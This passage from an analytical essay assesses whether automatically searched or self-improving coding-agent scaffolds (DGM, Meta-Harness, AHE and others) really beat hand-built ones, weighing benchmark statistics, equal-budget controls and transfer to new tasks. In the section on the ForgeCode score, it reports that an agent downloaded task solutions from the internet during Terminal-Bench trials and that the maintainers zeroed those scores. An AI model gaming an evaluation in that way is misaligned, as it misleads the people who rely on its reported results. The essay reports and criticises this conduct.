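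In the headline comparison, the new scaffold beats GPT-5 while running on a far smaller model, so both the model and the scaffold differ. Aider's figures for GPT-5 also show that seeing the test results once can add 36 points on this benchmark. A fair comparison with a human-designed scaffold would therefore need the same model and the same access to tests.

### Does a weak seed inflate the gain?

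The objection that a weak seed is easy to improve applies to DGM in particular. Its discoveries included viewing part of a file and replacing a piece of text, basic editor features that a person could have added in an afternoon after reading a few logs.

The table shows how much an agent's gain over its seed can differ from its lead over a hand-built scaffold. It includes the SWE-bench comparisons that have scores for both the seed and the hand-built scaffold on the same base model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the four models in the Live-SWE-agent tests.

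| System and tasks | Seed | Gain over seed | Lead over hand-built scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, 200 from SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 30.0 points | −1.0 (OpenHands) |
| HGM, 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | 8.2 points | 1.6 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| HGM, 207 unseen from SWE-bench Lite | 34.8% | 5.3 points | 0.5 (SWE-agent) |
| Live-SWE-agent, 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 70.6% | 4.8 points | 4.8 (mini-SWE-agent) |

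HGM's row for SWE-bench Verified is the clearest test of the objection. Its seed and mini-SWE-agent are both simple loops with only a shell, and both ran GPT-5 mini, yet the seed scored 6.6 points lower. Differences in prompts, settings or time limits could explain this gap, but a user could still have gotten 6.6 points of the 8.2-point gain by downloading mini-SWE-agent.

Part of the pattern is expected, because a better seed leaves fewer failures to fix. DGM's agent eliminated 38% of its seed's failures on SWE-bench. HGM eliminated 18% on SWE-bench Verified, and Live-SWE-agent eliminated 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Measured this way, the gap between the systems is much smaller than 30 points versus 5, but DGM, which had a weak seed, still improved the most.

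Zhang and colleagues say they kept the seed simple to show self-improvement clearly. That is reasonable for testing whether the mechanism works, because their control experiments start from the same seed, so its weakness can't explain the differences in score. When the original seed agent made every edit, the score on SWE-bench reached only 39.0%, compared with 50.0% for the full system. Always choosing the highest-scoring parent gave 39.7%, and editing only the latest version gave 23.0%. However, the full run cost about twice as much as the runs without self-improvement or without the archive, and the paper reports repeated runs only for Polyglot, so the exact differences are uncertain.

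A weak seed inflates DGM's gain, so the gain doesn't settle whether the search beats human designers. But a weak seed doesn't inflate the final score, and may lower it, because the search has to use its first rounds to rediscover ordinary editing tools. Comparing DGM's 50.0% with OpenHands's 51.0% is therefore meaningful regardless of the seed. If Zhang and colleagues had started from OpenHands, they might have gained only a few points, but any gain that held up on new tasks would have improved on the best open human design of the time.

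## Can a separate optimizer beat professionally engineered scaffolds?

The coding agents in the previous section rewrote themselves. In other systems, one agent edits another's scaffold. The editor can then be a strong commercial coding agent even if the scaffold is for a small, cheap model, and the search can start from a scaffold that engineers have already tuned. Two such systems, Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering, beat well-known professional scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Their leads were 1.7 and 5.1 points, which are small for a benchmark with so few tasks.

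### How Meta-Harness works

In many searches, the meta-agent sees only the scores of earlier scaffolds or short summaries of their runs. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meta-Harness* that this hides the causes of failure, because what a scaffold stores or shows the model can lead to a mistake many steps later. Their search saves everything as files, and the meta-agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks up what it needs.

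1. Score the seed scaffolds on the search set. Save the code, scores and execution traces of each one in its own folder.
2. Have the meta-agent search these folders with ordinary shell commands, work out what went wrong and write new scaffolds. It can build on any earlier candidate.
3. Run a quick test to catch scaffolds that don't work at all.
4. Score the others, save their files and go back to step 2.
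5. Return every scaffold that no other candidate beats on all the objectives, such as accuracy and prompt length.

A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. During the Terminal-Bench search, the meta-agent read a median of 82 files per round, with about equal shares of code and traces.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the traces helped in a search for text classification scaffolds. The best candidate scored 56.7% on the search set with the traces, 41.3% without them, and 38.7% when summaries replaced them. Independent attempts starting from the seed reached 44.2% with the same number of evaluations. El and colleagues found no benefit from past experience, perhaps because their meta-agent received only designs and scores.

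However, *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) found that optimizers rarely inspected failure traces in detail, and that doing so was not associated with larger gains. This finding is only a correlation. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of removing the traces, but on a single kind of task.

### Eighty lines on top of Terminus-KIRA

The Terminal-Bench search started from two hand-built scaffolds. Terminus 2 is a basic scaffold from the benchmark's team. Terminus-KIRA, by KRAFTON AI and Ludo Robotics, builds on it with a better way of calling tools, a limit on the length of command output, and a checklist the model must go through before it finishes. Lee and colleagues took the hand-built scaffolds' scores from the official leaderboard.

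| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | not listed | 29.8% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Goose | not listed | 35.5% |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |
| ForgeCode | 81.8% | not listed |

With Opus 4.6, KIRA's engineers improved on Terminus 2 by 11.8 points, and the search then added 1.7. With Haiku 4.5, the engineers added 5.4 points and the search added 3.9. Most of the discovered scaffold's advantage over Terminus 2 therefore came from the engineers.

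The search's main contribution was about 80 lines of code that run a shell command before the first model call. The command lists the working directory, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory, and the code adds this list to the prompt. This saves the two to four turns the model usually needs to gather the same information. The idea is simple, but KIRA's engineers hadn't implemented it. The new scaffold did better than KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks, mostly ones that need specialised software.

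The meta-agent found it in the seventh round, after six candidates had scored below KIRA. Lee and colleagues present the meta-agent's log as evidence of causal reasoning. The first two candidates scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below KIRA, and the meta-agent noticed that both contained the same new prompt. It restored the old prompt and kept the other changes, and the resulting candidate scored 1.1 points below KIRA. The diagnosis may be right, but these scores are weak evidence for it, because running the same scaffold twice could easily produce differences of this size. The scores are consistent with 90 trials per scaffold, of which KIRA passed 58 and the three candidates passed 53, 52 and 57.

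### The ForgeCode score

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% from its public code, and they suspect the result depends on unpublished components. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, ForgeCode's agent downloaded a solution from the internet in several trials and put it in the notes file it writes at the start of a task. The maintainers changed the scores of those trials to zero.

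Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 79.8% for late April 2026. If that is the corrected score, ForgeCode was still 3.4 points ahead of Meta-Harness. ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 1)* reports that the company assigned one engineer to the benchmark. In the comparison using Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness beat both of its seeds and every other hand-built scaffold except the one with the highest reported score.

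### Text classification and mathematics

Lee and colleagues also ran searches in two other areas and tested the winning scaffolds on held-out tasks. In text classification, the scaffold receives labelled examples one at a time, selects what to store, and then has the base model label new cases. ACE, the strongest human-designed baseline, has a model review its past attempts and keep organised notes. The few-shot baseline puts all the examples in the prompt.

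| Scaffold | Criminal charges | Diseases | Chemical reactions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, all examples | 29.0% | 78.3% | 15.0% | 40.8% |
| ACE | 29.0% | 77.8% | 16.0% | 40.9% |
| Meta-Harness | 45.0% | 86.8% | 14.0% | 48.6% |

The 7.7-point lead over ACE is substantial, but ACE was a weak baseline here, doing no better than the few-shot prompt. The discovered scaffold lists all the possible labels, shows the most relevant stored example of each, and adds pairs of similar examples with different labels. Choosing examples by their similarity to the new case is a common technique that the few-shot baselines didn't use, and it may account for part of the gain. The lead doesn't depend on one lucky candidate, though, since six of the eight scaffolds that the search returned beat ACE.

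The same scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that the search had never used, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 69.6% for the best few-shot prompt. It scored highest or tied for highest on six of the nine. This is better evidence of a general improvement than the Terminal-Bench result, although nobody had tuned the baselines for these datasets either.

For mathematics, the scaffold looks up solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000 and adds a few to the prompt. The search produced 109 candidates in 40 rounds. The winning candidate sorts problems into four types by keyword and uses a different lookup rule for each. Lee and colleagues tested it on 200 olympiad-level problems with five base models, including one they had used in the search.

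| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 34.1% |
| BM25, a standard keyword search | 37.5% |
| Dense retrieval, five examples | 38.1% |
| Meta-Harness | 38.8% |

A standard lookup method, without any search, provides most of the 4.7-point gain over no retrieval that the paper emphasises. The lead over BM25 is only 1.3 points, and the lead over dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning, is 0.7 points, or between one and two problems per model.

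### How Agentic Harness Engineering works

When a new version of a scaffold differs from the old one in several places, it is hard to know which change helped. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE) by keeping each part of the scaffold in separate files, so that the search can undo one change without affecting the others. The parts include the system prompt, the tools and their descriptions, a long-term memory, and middleware, which is code that can intervene between the model's turns. Each round has five steps.

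1. Run the current scaffold twice on every task.
2. Compare the results with the predictions that came with the previous edits, and undo the edits that didn't work.
3. Have one agent read the execution traces and write a report on each task, plus an overview.
4. Have the meta-agent edit the files. With each edit, it records the evidence of a failure, the likely cause, the tasks that the edit should fix and the tasks that it might break.
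5. Save the new version and start the next round.

The search returns the highest-scoring version. GPT-5.4 was the base model and also wrote the reports and made the edits. Ten rounds took about 32 hours.

The meta-agent predicted the effects of its own changes better than chance, but it was much better at predicting improvements than damage. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% improved, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. Only 11.8% of its warnings about damage were correct, compared with 5.6% for random guesses, and it missed almost nine in ten of the tasks that its edits broke.

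### A shell-only seed close to Codex

AHE's seed has one tool, a shell. Lin and colleagues report these scores with GPT-5.4. The first column also includes four easy tasks.

| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | 55 medium | 30 hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 47.2% | 52.7% | 33.3% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 74.5% | 40.0% |
| AHE's seed | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| Codex | 71.9% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| AHE, after ten rounds | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

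The seed was only 2.2 points (two tasks) behind OpenAI's Codex, so a small improvement would have been enough to overtake it. Still, a gain of 7.3 points is impressive from such a good seed. On the hard tasks, AHE solved one fewer task than Codex.

Lin and colleagues added parts of the final scaffold to the seed separately. The memory file, which holds 12 lessons from earlier failures, raised the score to 75.3%. The new tools raised it to 73.0% and the middleware to 71.9%, while the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. With only the memory file, the seed solved 63.3% of the hard tasks, more than either Codex or the full AHE scaffold. Lin and colleagues think that several parts of the full scaffold trigger the same final checks, which wastes turns on long tasks.

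The lead over Codex may be overstated. Codex's score in every category corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which suggests one run per task, so bad luck could have lowered the scores. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a web page that summarises results on the benchmark, gives 75.1% as OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4 with a specialised harness. AHE would lead that score by only 1.9 points.

AHE's tasks also had a one-hour time limit. Official submissions must keep each task's original limit, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems. The 77.0% is therefore not comparable with leaderboard scores.

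### What can 89 tasks show?

If a scaffold would solve a share p of all tasks of this kind, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.75 and n = 89, the standard error is 4.6 points. It is 5.1 points at Haiku 4.5's lower scores and about 9 points for the 30 hard tasks. These figures assume one attempt per task. More attempts reduce the effect of chance differences between runs, but not the effect of which tasks the benchmark includes.

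| Comparison | Lead | More than one standard error? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness over Terminus-KIRA, Opus 4.6 | 1.7 points | no |
| Meta-Harness over Goose, Haiku 4.5 | 2.1 points | no |
| ForgeCode's original score over Meta-Harness | 5.4 points | yes |
| AHE over its seed | 7.3 points | yes |
| AHE over Codex | 5.1 points | yes |
| Codex over AHE, hard tasks | 3.4 points | no |

A difference of one standard error is weak evidence, because chance alone produces a larger one about a third of the time. The difference between two scaffolds' scores also includes chance variation from both, although some of it cancels out when they attempt the same tasks. If AHE and Codex had different outcomes on 15 of the 89 tasks, the standard error of their difference would be about √15/89, or 4.4 points. AHE's lead of 5.1 points would then be suggestive but far from conclusive. Both searches also evaluated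 their candidates on the same tasks used for the reported results, which tends to inflate the winning candidate's score.

Running each scaffold many times helps show which is better on these particular tasks. Meta-Harness's 76.4% comes from 445 trials, five per task. Even then, a lead of 1.7 points could be luck, because the Terminal-Bench leaderboard for the revised version of the benchmark gives margins of error of 2.0 to 2.9 points. Scores vary more on smaller sets of tasks. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), three runs of Meta-Harness on 40 of the tasks had a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

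Faults in the tasks can affect scores more than the choice of scaffold. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, released in May 2026, corrected 28 of the 89 tasks, and the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1 points, about seven times Meta-Harness's lead over KIRA (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the corrections hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. Large differences between agents should therefore persist, but two agents less than two points apart could easily swap ranks.

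### Does AHE's scaffold work elsewhere?

Lin and colleagues ran the finished scaffold on SWE-bench Verified without changing it. It used 12% fewer tokens than its seed but solved only two more of the 500 tasks (75.6% versus 75.2%), so almost none of the 7.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench carried over to this different kind of coding task. The comparison did not include Codex or mini-SWE-agent.

The gains carried over better to other base models on the original 89 tasks.

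| Base model | Seed | AHE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 points |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 points |

With GPT-5.4, the gain was 2.3 points at both a lower and a higher reasoning setting. Scores rose in all five tests, so the scaffold does more than compensate for the habits of one model. But the tests used the same tasks that produced the 12 lessons in the scaffold's memory, and those lessons may help any model with them. Another test would be needed to show whether AHE also beats a professional scaffold on these models.

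### Tests by other researchers

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ADIAS*, compared both systems with a hand-built agent on held-out tasks. The hand-built agent alternates between reasoning and acting and has a simple memory. ADIAS, their own search, keeps a list of recurring failures and the fixes it has already tried. Every method used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each search ran for ten rounds of 15 training episodes.

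| Task | Hand-built | Meta-Harness | AHE | ADIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ-Bench) | 75.0 | 43.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 70.9 | 59.7 | 78.4 | 94.0 |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 38.0 | 24.0 | 35.0 | 91.0 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 39.1 | 46.0 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 38.1 | 26.5 | 42.6 | 56.3 |
| Average | 52.2 | 40.0 | 53.9 | 78.4 |

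Meta-Harness lost to the hand-built agent on four of the five benchmarks, and AHE lost on two. Meta-Harness probably did worse because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also had to act as the meta-agent, a job Lee and colleagues gave to the much stronger Opus 4.6. Jiang and colleagues also had an interest in their own system winning. Still, neither earlier search reliably beat an ordinary hand-built agent in this comparison.

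ADIAS beat the hand-built agent on every benchmark, by 26 points on average. This is a strong result on held-out tasks, but the baseline was a general design rather than a professional product. In the crafting game, the agent repeatedly typed "get quartz" when the game required "get 1 quartz", and ADIAS found and fixed the problem.

*MemoHarness* (2026) reports a larger lead over a professional scaffold. It scored 80.6% on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.3-Codex, 8.4 points more than the Codex scaffold. All the scores in this comparison are consistent with a test set of 36 tasks, so the lead is probably only three tasks. The paper also warns that comparisons with finished products don't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

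Ursekar and colleagues tested optimizers more strictly. They gave five recent models a simple seed scaffold, a fixed number of test runs and full control of the code, then scored the final versions on held-out tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the ten combinations of model and coding tool eliminated an average of 13% of the seed's failures, and the best result was 29%, by Claude Opus 5. For comparison, AHE eliminated 24% of its seed's failures, and the engineers who turned Terminus 2 into KIRA eliminated 32% with Opus 4.6. The AHE and KIRA figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from tasks that the designers could use during development.

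Newer models have left little room for improvement on this benchmark. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports 87.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 87.3% for GPT-6 Astra, both with the basic Terminus 2 scaffold. Professional scaffolds can still add a few points. On a July 2026 copy of the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with Codex and 78.2% with Terminus 2. Claude Code beat Terminus 2 by 2.7 to 4.3 points with three Claude models. None of the leaderboard's 13 entries used a discovered scaffold.

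The harder Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, and the best models solve about 34% of them. Its first published scores also come from professional products, including Codex and Claude Code. A search could raise scores far more there than on the earlier versions, but so could the engineers who maintain those products.

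## Do the gains come from better design or from more attempts?

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) ran its agent at least 1,780 times on the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks before it returned a scaffold. The same budget would have been enough to run the unchanged seed scaffold 20 times on every task. Unless a search beats that alternative, its gains may come from the extra attempts rather than the new design. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, compares the two at equal budgets. Repeated attempts with the seed did better than evolving a new scaffold on Terminal-Bench, but revising the scaffold did better on unfamiliar games.

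### A control that redesigns nothing

A scaffold search edits the scaffold and repeatedly runs the agent on the same tasks. The repeated runs can look like progress even if every edit is useless, because an agent that fails a task once may solve it on a later try. Someone reading the log would see a failure, an edit, and then a success, and would credit the edit.

A researcher can separate the effect of better design from the effect of more attempts by giving the unchanged seed agent the same number of runs and the same feedback. The vote of ten served this purpose in the mathematics test by Gideoni and colleagues. For coding agents, Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of using five runs per task, all starting from a scaffold with only a shell.

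- Parallel sampling runs the seed five times independently and picks one of the results.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the seed, but each run continues from the previous solution and the feedback on it.
- Shared evolution runs one scaffold on all the tasks, has a meta-agent revise it, and repeats this for five rounds. It uses AHE's loop, and the paper calls it Harness Evolution.
- Per-task revision has the meta-agent revise the scaffold for one particular task after each attempt at it. The paper calls this Harness Scaling.

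Only shared evolution produces a scaffold meant for other tasks. The budget counts runs of the agent but not the work of editing the scaffold, so it slightly favours the two methods that edit.

### Five runs on Terminal-Bench

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the corrected version of the benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The methods could use the results of the benchmark's own tests in one condition, and only feedback that the model generated in the other. These are the average scores over the three models.

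| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, one run | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Shared evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Per-task revision | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Without tests, shared evolution did slightly worse than its seed, while parallel sampling gained 4.1 points. With tests, shared evolution gained 2.1 points and parallel sampling gained 14.4. The half-point difference between parallel sampling and per-task revision without tests is not meaningful, because the seed's own average moved by 0.6 points between the two conditions.

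Results varied by model. With Opus 4.6 and no tests, per-task revision scored highest, at 76.0%, compared with 74.7% for parallel sampling and 73.0% for sequential refinement. With tests, it raised Opus from 69.9% to 83.1%. The three-model averages imply that the two GPT models gained an average of only about five points, so a model may need to be quite strong before its revisions help.

The edits were mostly sensible. When one agent used up its time installing the wrong version of a compiler tool, the meta-agent wrote the right version into the prompt. When another agent opened a damaged database and destroyed the file it needed for the repair, the meta-agent added a rule to make a backup first. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that most of these edits recorded a fix for one task, and a competent agent could often work out the same fix within a single run. The hardest tasks stayed unsolved,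 and the growing prompt may have cancelled some of the gains.

### Choosing an answer with the tests

Parallel sampling scored 82.0% with access to the tests, which let it return a passing attempt whenever there was one. A deployed agent usually has no access to the tests that decide whether its answer is correct, so a user could not expect that score. The comparison with shared evolution is also uneven, because the 69.7% comes from single runs of an evolved scaffold, while parallel sampling could choose among five answers.

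A more even comparison counts a task as solved for each method if at least one of its five runs passed. The paper reports these scores for Opus 4.6.

| Method | pass@1 as reported | Any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Sequential refinement | 83.1% | 90.4% |
| Shared evolution | 73.0% | 83.2% |
| Per-task revision | 83.1% | 89.9% |

By this measure, five runs with a changing scaffold solved about as many tasks as five runs with a fixed one. I think this is the clearest evidence in the paper that the shared edits achieved very little. The two methods that learn from earlier attempts at the same task did about five points better than independent attempts. It made almost no difference whether they applied what they learned to the solution or to the scaffold.

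Without tests, parallel sampling still beat shared evolution by 4.9 points. This condition is closer to ordinary use, and the objection about choosing doesn't apply to it.

### Spreading the cost over later tasks

Scores on the search tasks also don't measure the main attraction of a discovered scaffold, which is that people can reuse it. In this experiment, shared evolution took 5 × 89 = 445 runs, after which each new task needs only one run. Parallel sampling needs five runs for every new task. For n new tasks, the totals are 445 + n and 5n, which are equal at about 111 tasks. For a search with 1,780 runs, like the original AHE, the totals are equal at 445 tasks. A company that uses a coding agent heavily could exceed either number of tasks in a day.

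Wang, Zhu and colleagues kept 34 tasks out of the search for better scaffolds. The evolved scaffolds scored no higher on average on these tasks than the seed scaffold the search started from, so the search didn't help with new tasks here.

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding and concludes that harness optimization is worthwhile only when the search uses far less compute than methods that test a whole population of candidates. That is reasonable for the harnesses it studies, which individual users build and where every extra candidate requires another full run of the agent. It is too strong as a general rule, because a search that uses a lot of compute can still be worthwhile if it produces a real improvement and enough people use it.

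Searches that need fewer runs also lower the threshold. On GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants, *AutoSaddler* reached 72.3% on the development tasks after about 1,000 runs, while GEPA and Meta-Harness used about 2,800 and levelled off at 64.6% and 61.5%. AutoSaddler also beat both by at least 7.4 points on separate test tasks. These figures only compare searches with each other, so they don't show whether AutoSaddler beats repeated attempts.

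### Was the re-test too weak?

Lin and colleagues ran the original AHE for ten rounds with at least two runs per task, while Wang, Zhu and colleagues used five rounds with one run per task. With only one run, the meta-agent can't tell whether the scaffold always fails a task or just had bad luck, so it may try to repair something that isn't broken.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also switched off AHE's exploration agent, which looks outside the benchmark for scaffolds that other people have already tuned for it. They argue that importing such a scaffold isn't the same as discovering an improvement from feedback. Switching the agent off is the right choice for testing whether the evolution loop works. But they therefore tested a reduced version of AHE, and their result doesn't refute the gain from 69.7% to 77.0% that Lin and colleagues measured with the full system.

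The number of rounds probably isn't the explanation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten runs per task for Opus 4.6, the model on which scaffold evolution had worked best.

| Method | Without tests, 5 runs → 10 | With tests, 5 runs → 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 74.7% → 73.6% | 84.8% → 88.7% |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0% → 71.6% | 83.1% → 89.6% |
| Shared evolution | 71.4% → 71.9% | 73.0% → 73.6% |
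| Per-task revision | 76.0% → 73.6% | 83.1% → 90.5% |

Five more rounds raised shared evolution's score by about half a point. When the tests were available, per-task revision overtook parallel sampling by 1.8 points, a difference the paper describes as within the variation between runs. Without tests, no method clearly benefited from the larger budget, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute to noise in the model's own feedback.

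Longer searches did help in *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models improve agent harnesses. Scores for both Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 rose when the budget grew from 10 rounds and 24 hours to 20 rounds and 48 hours. But the experiment only compares a longer search with a shorter one, so it doesn't show how the seed would have scored with another 24 hours of attempts.

More rounds may also be a poor use of extra money. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) recommends several independent searches over one long one, and says extra rounds help only if the meta-agent diagnoses failures well. It recommends using a strong model as the meta-agent and giving it detailed evidence of failures. In the re-test, GPT-5.4 mini had to revise its own scaffold, which may be one reason the averages look so poor.

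### More reliable, or able to solve more?

A better scaffold can raise pass@1 in two ways. It can make the agent succeed more often on tasks that it sometimes solves already, or it can bring new tasks within reach. Repeated attempts are a substitute for the first but not for the second. If p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

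If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 64 this is 99.9%, so a scaffold that raises p to 0.4 hardly matters to someone who can make 64 attempts and recognise a correct answer. If p is zero, more attempts won't help, and only a different scaffold or model can.

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used this to examine scaffolds from Meta-Harness. They ran the seed and the discovered scaffold up to 64 or 128 times on every task and counted the tasks each solved at least once.

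On the criminal-charges data, one of the text classification tasks from the original Meta-Harness paper, the discovered scaffold raised the single-attempt score of the small model GPT-OSS-20B by 25.1 points. After 64 attempts, the lead was 3 points. The discovered scaffold had solved 56 of 100 cases and the seed 53, including seven that the seed missed, but it missed four that the seed solved. Most of the improvement therefore came from succeeding more often on cases that the model could already get right. On the disease data, the discovered scaffold solved slightly fewer cases than the seed after 64 attempts.

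Design mattered more when the agent had to find information or act. One HotpotQA question asks about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The seed's second search repeated the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the page on the producer, George Litto. More attempts were unlikely to help. The discovered scaffold searched for the name it had just found. It reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

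Such cases were less common among the hardest HotpotQA questions. Two discovered scaffolds solved between 70.7% and 73.2% of these in 128 attempts, compared with 70.7% for the seed, a difference of at most one question. On hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone and web applications by writing code, they solved 88.9% and 92.1%, compared with 82.5% for the seed, or four to six more tasks. But the unchanged seed also reached 92.1% when Kim and colleagues set the same base model to high reasoning effort, and neither discovered scaffold beat this setting on the hard tasks at any number of attempts. Longer reasoning is another way to use more computation without redesigning the scaffold, so a fair control should probably include it.

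### Games with unknown rules

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves scaffold evolution little room to improve agents. Agents already solve most of its tasks, and a shell and a basic prompt are enough for those. The researchers therefore turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the agent's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to its own, capped slightly above human level. An agent that takes 40 actions where a person needs 20 scores (20/40)², or 25%, for that level. Later levels count more toward the score.

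This time the search started from a good scaffold. VISTA, a hand-built system for visual games, gives Claude Code or Codex a written memory and tools for inspecting images. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used a version without the memory as the fixed scaffold. In two other versions, the agent could revise parts of its own scaffold while it played. Every version played the 25 public games, with up to 2,000 actions per game.

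| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex, fixed | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without memory, fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA, agent revises its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, agent revises the whole scaffold | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Revising the whole scaffold raised the score by 34.2 points with Opus 4.8 and by 17.1 with GPT-5.6 Terra. With Opus, 19 of the 25 games improved and four got worse, far more improvements than chance would produce. The baseline was the same agent with the same number of actions.

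Most of the benefit seems to come from small programs that the agents wrote for themselves. In a game about matching symbols, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the size of the symbols. When it could revise only its memory, it spent more than 1,300 actions trying combinations on the second level and never solved it. When it could write tools, it wrote one that read the symbols exactly from the pixels, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions. In a puzzle with rotating rings of tiles, Opus 4.8 wrote a program that searched for the shortest solution. It finished the last level in 20 actions, compared with 133 when it could only take notes.

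However, the lead over a human design is smaller than 34 points. VISTA's designers gave it a memory that the agent updates during play, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues count as scaffold evolution. If VISTA is treated as the hand-built opponent, the leads are 18.2 and 12.3 points, as the last two rows of the table show. People also wrote the interface through which the agent creates its tools. As with Live-SWE-agent, one could call the result a better hand-built scaffold that lets the model write code while it works.

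The budgets were equal only in game actions. The scoring rules did not count reasoning or running one's own tools, so an agent can save many actions by planning a whole level inside a program. With GPT-5.6 Terra, revising everything instead of only memory raised the average number of completed levels only from 4.6 to 4.8 out of 7.3, so most of that gain was in efficiency. A better model may also remove the advantage of revising everything. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5, using the version that revises only its memory.

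EdgeBench, the second set of games, has a stricter budget. The agent has 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays a game such as NetHack or manages a simulated theme park. The agent has to wait while the meta-agent revises the scaffold, and that time counts towards the 12 hours. The starting scaffolds were Claude Code for Opus 4.8 and Codex for GPT-5.4. Over five games with two runs each, refining the program under a fixed scaffold gave an average best score of 48.3 with Opus and 45.9 with GPT-5.4. Revising the scaffold for each task raised these averages to 54.7 and 49.8. More than half of the gain with Opus came from NetHack. With GPT-5.4, scores fell slightly on two of the five games.

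These gains are modest, but they come from professional scaffolds and a budget that includes revision. They also avoid the problem with the tests on Terminal-Bench, because a game gives every player a score.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why games suit scaffold evolution. Games are hard enough to leave room for improvement, their unfamiliar rules force the agent to adapt, and they provide detailed feedback during play. Kim and colleagues' results fit this account, since it was also mainly in interactive tasks that their discovered scaffolds let the agent solve problems it otherwise couldn't. But nobody has tested the three reasons separately. Other differences from the Terminal-Bench experiment could also have contributed to the gains. In the game experiments, the scaffold could change in the middle of a task, and all the models except GPT-5.4 were newer.

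All the favourable results come from per-task revision. The agent developed tools for a game while playing it, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues didn't test those tools on other games. The game experiments didn't include shared evolution, which most of the searches in earlier sections use.

### Simple sampling in other searches

Evolutionary search has a similar problem outside scaffold design. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 per problem to improve nine mathematical bounds, for example on how tightly circles fit into a square. Independent sampling, the crude method from their AIME test, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and a variant that showed the model some earlier programs did so on six. On ten optimization problems, with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per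 mathematical problem, so luck may have decided some of these results. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used more than 3.1 million model outputs to reduce the effect of luck. It compared 30 search procedures at equal budgets on 12 combinations of a model and a mathematical problem. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no procedure was significantly better across the 12 combinations than a baseline that keeps modifying the best program so far. The full version of OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, ranked lowest. The best procedure differed between combinations, so starting several and dropping the weak ones early raised the average score from 84.4% to 85.8% for the same budget.

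## Do tuned scaffolds keep their lead on new tasks?

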